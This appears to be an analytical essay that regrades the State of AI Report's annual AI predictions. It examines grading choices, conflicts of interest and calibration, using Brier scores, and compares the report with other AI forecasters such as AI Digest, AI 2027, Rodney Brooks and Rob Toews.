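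On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

These results strengthen the case for the prediction but don't quite settle it. The ballot measures were votes on data centres themselves, while the prediction was about midterm elections and races for governor. Showing that the issue swayed one of those would require evidence that it changed who won. A partial is still reasonable, although a lenient grader could now call it a hit. The State of AI Report already lists this prediction first on its page of successful predictions, while noting that the official grade was a partial.

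Benaich and Hogarth handled an earlier unfinished event differently. In 2020 they predicted that Nvidia would not "end up completing" its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and in October 2021 they graded this a hit because the deal hadn't closed and regulators were investigating it. The companies had said from the start that the deal would take about 18 months, so even on schedule it wouldn't have closed by then. The prediction proved right four months after the grade, when Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. Leaving such predictions open until the event is over would avoid all three problems.

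### Can anyone grade "AGI 2027"?

One of the nine open predictions is just "AGI 2027", with no condition attached. In the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) found no definition of AGI in the report's published explanation, which gives only the fast pace of AI progress as the reason to expect AGI in 2027. Lee concluded that this prediction can't be graded, although the other eight name events that a grader can check.

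Benaich's 2023 and 2024 decks define AGI as machines that could equal and later surpass people at every kind of mental work with economic value. An outside grader could use this definition, but it would be very demanding, because the prediction would miss if people remained better at even one such task. Benaich also hasn't said that the definition applies to the new prediction.

The grade could easily depend on how AGI is defined. Lee compares the prediction with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date, assuming that AGI arrives this century, was 2050. Under a looser definition, some people could say AGI is already here. Lee also considers the argument that leaving the term undefined is more honest, since any definition largely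 determines the answer. That may justify using an undefined term in a slogan, but it doesn't help someone grade a prediction.

The deadline is unclear too, because the next edition should come out in October 2027, nearly three months before the year ends. The graders set a bad precedent when they gave the vague 2018 prediction about deep learning a partial while unsure how to evaluate it. Benaich could avoid these problems by publishing a definition, a test and a date well before he grades the prediction, as his team did for two of the 2025 predictions.

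### The record after regrading

The table lists the fourteen changes that seem best supported, including three to safety and policy predictions.

| Set | Prediction | Published grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Research institution "goes dark" | Hit | Partial |
| 2018 | Deep learning stays dominant | Partial | Hit |
| 2021 | Small hybrid vision models | Hit | Partial |
| 2021 | Transformer world models | Hit | Partial |
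| 2022 | Ten times Chinchilla's data | Hit | Partial |
| 2022 | Nvidia and an AGI organisation | Partial | Hit |
| 2023 | AI song in the charts | Hit | Partial |
| 2023 | Purchase of a chip company | Hit | Miss |
| 2023 | Major AI stock listing | Partial | Hit |
| 2023 | GPU debt funds | Miss | Partial |
| 2023 | Election investigation | Partial | Miss |
| 2024 | Viral app by a non-coder | Hit | Miss |
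| 2025 | Emergency debate at NATO or the UN | Partial | Miss |
| 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws | Partial | Miss |

These changes leave 29 hits, 13 partials and 27 misses. The strict hit rate falls from 48% to 42%, and the half-credit rate from 57% to 51%.

Other graders would grade some predictions differently. Downgrading the seven doubtful hits without upgrading anything gives 26 hits out of 69, or 38%. A very strict grader might also reject the three borderline hits and the one about money for alignment, leaving 22, or 32%. A very generous grader could keep every published hit, accept the three upgrades, and count the chip-backed loans and the data-centre votes as full hits, for a total of 38, or 55%.

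The regrading also makes the poor result for 2025 look a little less unusual. All seven downgraded hits come from earlier sets, whose combined strict rate drops from 53% to 46%, while the 2025 set stays at 20%. Lee reports a promise in the 2026 edition to grade predictions with several conditions on all of them instead of the easiest one. The older predictions about the vision models and the world models would not have counted as hits under that rule, so part of the decline in 2025 probably comes from stricter grading.

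### The team's reply and its conflict of interest

The team writes on the State of AI Report's accuracy page that grading involves judgment but "the evidence to disagree is on the page". This is a fair reply to many of these objections. It is largely true, and most forecasters publish nothing comparable. But the reasons given for the grades rarely include dates, so a reader can't tell from the scorecard that Formula Bot's success came too early. Readers also can't see what a reason leaves out, such as the chip-backed loans.

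Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, but he invests in the industry that he makes and grades predictions about. In his letter for the 2026 edition, he names five holdings: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent. None of them appears in a published reason for a grade. Odyssey builds models that simulate interactive worlds, so the prediction closest to any of these businesses was one about a video game that AI generates in real time, which Benaich graded a miss.

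There is little sign, then, that Benaich has skewed his grades to help particular companies. Reputation is a more likely source of bias. A venture capital firm sells its judgment about where technology is going, so a good public record of predictions is useful advertising. That gives Benaich a reason to be generous in close cases, although he also published a strict hit rate of 20% for his latest set. An independent grader could assess each year's ten or so predictions from the original deck before Benaich announces his own verdicts. Benaich could then publish both sets of grades.

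## What can this record show about forecasting skill?

Even perfect grading would only show how many predictions came true, and that number means little without knowing how likely they were beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are like "will the sun rise tomorrow morning", and concludes that the only way to judge forecasters is to compare them with each other. Benaich is hard to compare with other forecasters because he publishes his predictions without probabilities.

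### Two forecasters with the same hit rate

Suppose Ana and Ben made the same ten predictions and five came true, so both had a hit rate of 50%. Ana gave each prediction a 90% chance. Ben gave five a 70% chance, and four of those came true. He gave the other five a 30% chance, and one of those came true.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Each of Ana's hits adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each of her misses adds 0.9² = 0.81, so her average is 0.41. Ben was on the right side of 50% eight times, adding 0.3² = 0.09 each time, and on the wrong side twice, adding 0.7² = 0.49 each time, so his average is 0.17. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could say 50% every time and score 0.25, which is better than Ana's score. Ben is also much better calibrated than Ana, since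 about as many of his predictions came true as his probabilities implied.

Benaich could be like Ana or like Ben. When he predicted that a game generated by AI in real time would top the Twitch charts, he may have thought it probable, or he may have given it a 10% chance and thought it worth mentioning. Someone planning around his predictions would want to know which. Without stated probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration for the 69 graded predictions.

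### How unlikely were the predictions?

The State of AI Report team argues that its hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip because most of its predictions are about "low base-rate events", such as a particular acquisition collapsing or spending crossing a threshold within a year. It adds that predicting nothing unusual will happen would score well without being informative.

At least five of the predictions were that the status quo would continue. Benaich and Hogarth predicted that deep learning would stay dominant (2018), that self-driving cars would remain in research and development (2019) and that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm (2020). Benaich later predicted that global AI governance would stay mostly voluntary (2023) and that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position (2024). Four of these five were hits and one was a partial. The other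 64 predictions had 29 hits, or 45%, so the status quo predictions raised the overall strict hit rate by only about three percentage points.

The Arm prediction shows how much difficulty depends on wording. It would come true if the deal was still unfinished after a year, and the companies already planned to take longer than that. Expecting the deal to collapse was bolder, because most announced takeovers go through. The prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019 was also safer than it looked, because it was published at the end of June, when half the year was over. Waymo, the leader, announced its ten-millionth mile in October 2018 and its twenty-millionth in January 2020, so the company was never close to the limit.

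Some of the predictions left after removing the status quo ones were about things that had already begun to happen, so they weren't necessarily unlikely. In 2019 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that universities would set up undergraduate degrees in AI. Carnegie Mellon University had announced one in May 2018, and the State of AI Report scorecard cites that program's first students as evidence that the prediction came true. In 2022 they predicted that one of the five biggest technology companies would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on AGI or open-source AI. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. Other predictions were unlikely, such as ASML reaching a market value of $500 billion within a year. ASML was worth about $165 billion when they graded that prediction.

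The team chose a 2020 prediction as its most important correct one. Benaich and Hogarth predicted that attention-based networks, the family that includes transformers, would move from language to computer vision and set new records there. In the State of AI Report's list of successes, the team correctly says that it made this prediction before the Vision Transformer paper came out, but the gap was only a few days. The 2020 edition appeared on 1 October. Researchers were discussing the paper, then an anonymous conference submission, by 3 October, and its Google authors posted a signed version on 22 October.

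The trend was already visible by then. In May 2020 Facebook researchers published DETR, which used a transformer to detect objects in photographs, and in June OpenAI showed that a transformer trained on pixels could learn to classify images. Neither system had overtaken the established methods, so Benaich and Hogarth still deserve credit for predicting that such networks would do so within a year.

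People also disagree about which predictions were hard. The team thinks its most difficult success was the 2024 prediction that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's R1 did so in January 2025, though by less than one percentage point on each of the three tests listed in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* The LessWrong commentary *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* called the same prediction "an easy call". Both judgments were made after R1's release, too late to judge the difficulty fairly.

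### What outsiders expected from the 2025 set

Some outside opinions of the 2025 predictions were published in the week or so after the predictions came out. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a review in the AI newsletter The Batch, said the predictions "mostly seem like matters of course". A year earlier, *A Year of Contending Forces* (2024), in the same newsletter, praised the report for making clear predictions and assessing its own accuracy.

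The Batch gave three examples of predictions it considered matters of course: AI agents making more than 5% of a big retailer's online sales, an AI-made film attracting a large audience, and resistance to data centres swaying state elections. Benaich graded the first a miss and the other two partials.

The newsletter was right that the trends were easy to see, but the predictions also set conditions that were hard to meet. According to State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, the software company Salesforce attributed about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI, meaning that an AI system had helped somebody choose. The prediction was about purchases that an agent carried out from start to finish, which were still a small fraction of sales.

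The LessWrong commentary called the same ten predictions "aggressive". It collected probabilities for all ten from two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and included early prices from Manifold, the play-money forecasting site, for five of them.

| Prediction | GPT-5-Pro | Sonnet | Manifold | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping by agents | 18% | 8% | | Miss |
| Lab returns to open models | 22% | 25% | | Hit |
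| Scientific discovery by agents | 36% | 15% | 60% | Partial |
| Emergency debate at NATO or the UN | 25% | 12% | | Partial |
| AI-generated game tops Twitch | 14% | 3% | | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" | 25% | 20% | 29% | Miss |
| AI film | 68% | 55% | | Partial |
| Chinese lab leads a leaderboard | 74% | 60% | 34% | Hit |
| Data centres sway elections | 23% | 18% | 41% | Partial |
| Trump's order on state laws | 35% | 35% | 19% | Partial |
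| Expected hits | 3.4 | 2.5 | | 2 hits |

The odds for Trump's order were for an easier version of the prediction, which didn't require a Supreme Court ruling.

GPT-5-Pro's probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits, and Sonnet's add up to 2.5. Benaich got two. If GPT-5-Pro's probabilities were right and the predictions were independent, the number of hits would typically vary by about 1.4 in either direction, so two is an ordinary result. It gives no sign that Benaich knew something the models' probabilities didn't reflect. The 20% hit rate is also much less embarrassing than it looks beside the previous year's 50%.

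Half the set was graded partial, so the ranking of these forecasters depends on whether partials count as misses or hits. If they count as misses, Sonnet has a Brier score of 0.13 and GPT-5-Pro 0.16, while someone who gave every prediction a 53% chance, the report's strict hit rate until then, would score 0.27. If they count as hits, the order reverses, with 0.24 for the constant 53% forecast, 0.29 for GPT-5-Pro and 0.36 for Sonnet.

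The two correct predictions also need careful interpretation. A correct prediction that others thought unlikely is usually the best evidence of skill, and the one about open models seems to qualify, since Manifold users still gave it only a 15% chance on 25 March 2026. But its grade was one of the borderline ones.

The other hit was the prediction that a Chinese lab would lead a major leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in July 2026, on a leaderboard for web development. The team had earlier written in State of AI Report's essay on the prediction that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad ability. By that standard, Kimi K3's lead deserves a grade of partial at most. The prediction's original wording was looser, and the LessWrong commentary noted at the time that it left room for other leaderboards.

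Manifold prices are imperfect estimates of whether a prediction will come true, because many of these markets resolve according to Benaich's grades. The organiser of *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* promised to follow the report's rulings strictly, so traders had to guess how Benaich would grade as well as what would happen. On 20 September 2024, less than two weeks before it was due to close, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip* stood at 31%. There was no sign of such a deal, but Benaich graded the reworded prediction a hit, so traders who had bet on a generous grade were right.

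Odds of this kind for every year would largely settle whether Benaich and Hogarth have any special skill. If the predictions in all eight graded sets had been as hard as GPT-5-Pro thought the 2025 set was, an ordinary forecaster would expect about 23 hits out of 69. The published total of 33 would then be very good, more than two standard deviations above that. The recomputed total of 29 would be much weaker evidence of skill. If the average prediction had an even chance of coming true, the expected number would be 34 or 35, and the record would show no skill. The 2025 set was probably harder than most, so the expected number is likely to be somewhere between these two estimates.

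The scorecard's reader vote could help assess forecasting skill in future if the team saved the totals on a fixed date soon after publication. A vote is a crude substitute for probabilities, though, because if every visitor thought an event was 60% likely, they would all vote yes.

### How others make and grade predictions

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, mostly as numbers. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

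| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
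| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey period. This raised the baseline to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasts for those two benchmarks were less bold than they look.

Forecasts like these show the size and direction of each error. The group was almost exactly right about two of the benchmarks and expected about half the revenue that the companies reached. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that people who expected revenue to triple would still have been far too low even with the correct figure. Under the State of AI Report's system, a prediction that revenue would pass $16 billion would count as correct, and the grade wouldn't show that actual revenue was about twice that.

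People can also check a numerical forecast before the year is over. By AI Digest's May update, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), an OpenAI model had already passed the median human expert on RE-Bench.

AI Digest also asked for the probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the group a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody by, but a score can be calculated because the answers were probabilities.

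AI Digest could also rank the participants because they all answered the same questions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra ranked third. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not a cross-section of experts.

Grading can also measure how late a predicted event is. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in AI 2027, the project's own scenario of very fast AI progress. On the scenario's numerical predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

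This approach would suit the State of AI Report, whose team says its misses are mostly about timing. For example, a grade could have shown how late Benaich's prediction of a billion-dollar training run was. But the approach still leaves choices to the graders. Seven of AI 2027's 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the pace from about 65% to 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%.

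Only one of these other forecasters has been grading himself for as long as the State of AI Report. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026) is his eighth review of them. He plans to continue until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime (meaning not before 2050). As the years pass, he marks each date as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. Brooks concludes that his predictions held up "pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall.

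Like Benaich, Brooks gives no probabilities, and a "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens before the given date. His predictions were difficult because many people disagreed with them. He recalls that readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. He also acknowledges luck. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and build on a paper that already existed. Large language models met both conditions, but Brooks says he had no idea that they would be the big thing. He also considered predicting a collapse in the price of Bitcoin but left it out because he knew too little about the subject.

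Benaich's closest counterpart is Rob Toews of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, who publishes ten AI predictions a year in *Forbes* and marks each one right or wrong. According to Radical Ventures (2024), Toews was wrong that the image-generation company Stability AI would shut down in 2024 and right that the best closed models would stay ahead of the best open ones by a meaningful margin. DeepSeek released R1 weeks later, which made Benaich's nearly opposite prediction about o1 right as well. Both investors got credit because the release came after Toews's deadline but before Benaich's.

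Manifold users also bet on Toews's predictions. One market, *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, gave one of his predictions for 2026 a 63% chance. With enough of these probabilities, one could compare the two investors fairly by checking whose predictions came true more often than the market odds implied.

Benaich's record does have advantages over these others. It covers eight graded years, while the AI Digest and AI 2027 results cover one, and its subjects range from drug discovery to elections. It also lists all the misses on one page, nearly all in their original wording.

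### Does the team learn from its misses?

The team has published post-mortems of some of its misses. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains why Benaich expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off in 2025. The robots were expensive and hard to integrate, and few customers had shown they would keep buying them. He assumed investors would wait for better evidence. Instead, they paid for the chance that humanoids would become a major platform. The robot maker Figure raised over $1 billion of the year's $3 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation nineteen months earlier. Investment would have grown even without Figure's round.

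The team draws the specific, usable lesson that a forecast about robots should state whether it concerns technical ability, repeat customers, costs or investors' willingness to pay. The team also admits that its doubts about the robots themselves are still unresolved, so it doesn't use those doubts to excuse the miss.

Benaich was strict in grading the Apple prediction a miss, because it got the trend right and the company wrong, which fits the report's own definition of a partial. Of the nine predictions for 2027, only the one about Visa or Mastercard names specific companies. The others mostly refer to groups, such as American labs or US states. This avoids the risk of naming the wrong company, but it also makes the predictions easier to get right. For example, any one of fifty states can pass the predicted law on AI agents that cancel contracts for consumers.

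The predictions about AI chip startups test forecasting skill over a longer period. In 2021 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a large company would buy at least one of five named startups, including Graphcore and Cerebras. In 2022 they predicted that a prominent chip startup would shut down or sell for less than half its latest valuation. Both predictions were misses. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company would buy a chip startup, which also didn't happen as he had worded it. In 2024 he switched to predicting that Nvidia's challengers would fail to gain ground, and that prediction was a hit.

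Benaich and Hogarth had been right about the startups' weakness for years. In July 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought Graphcore, reportedly for about $600 million, far below its peak valuation of $2.8 billion. The sale came nine months too late for the 2022 prediction. They couldn't predict when a struggling company would run out of money or accept a bad offer, and Benaich stopped trying after three failed attempts.

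Benaich may since have gone further in avoiding subjects he predicts badly. None of the 2025 predictions or the nine for 2027 is labelled "investment" or "hardware", two of the three topics with the worst results. Avoiding them is sensible, and Brooks did the same with Bitcoin, but it could raise Benaich's hit rate without making him any better at forecasting.
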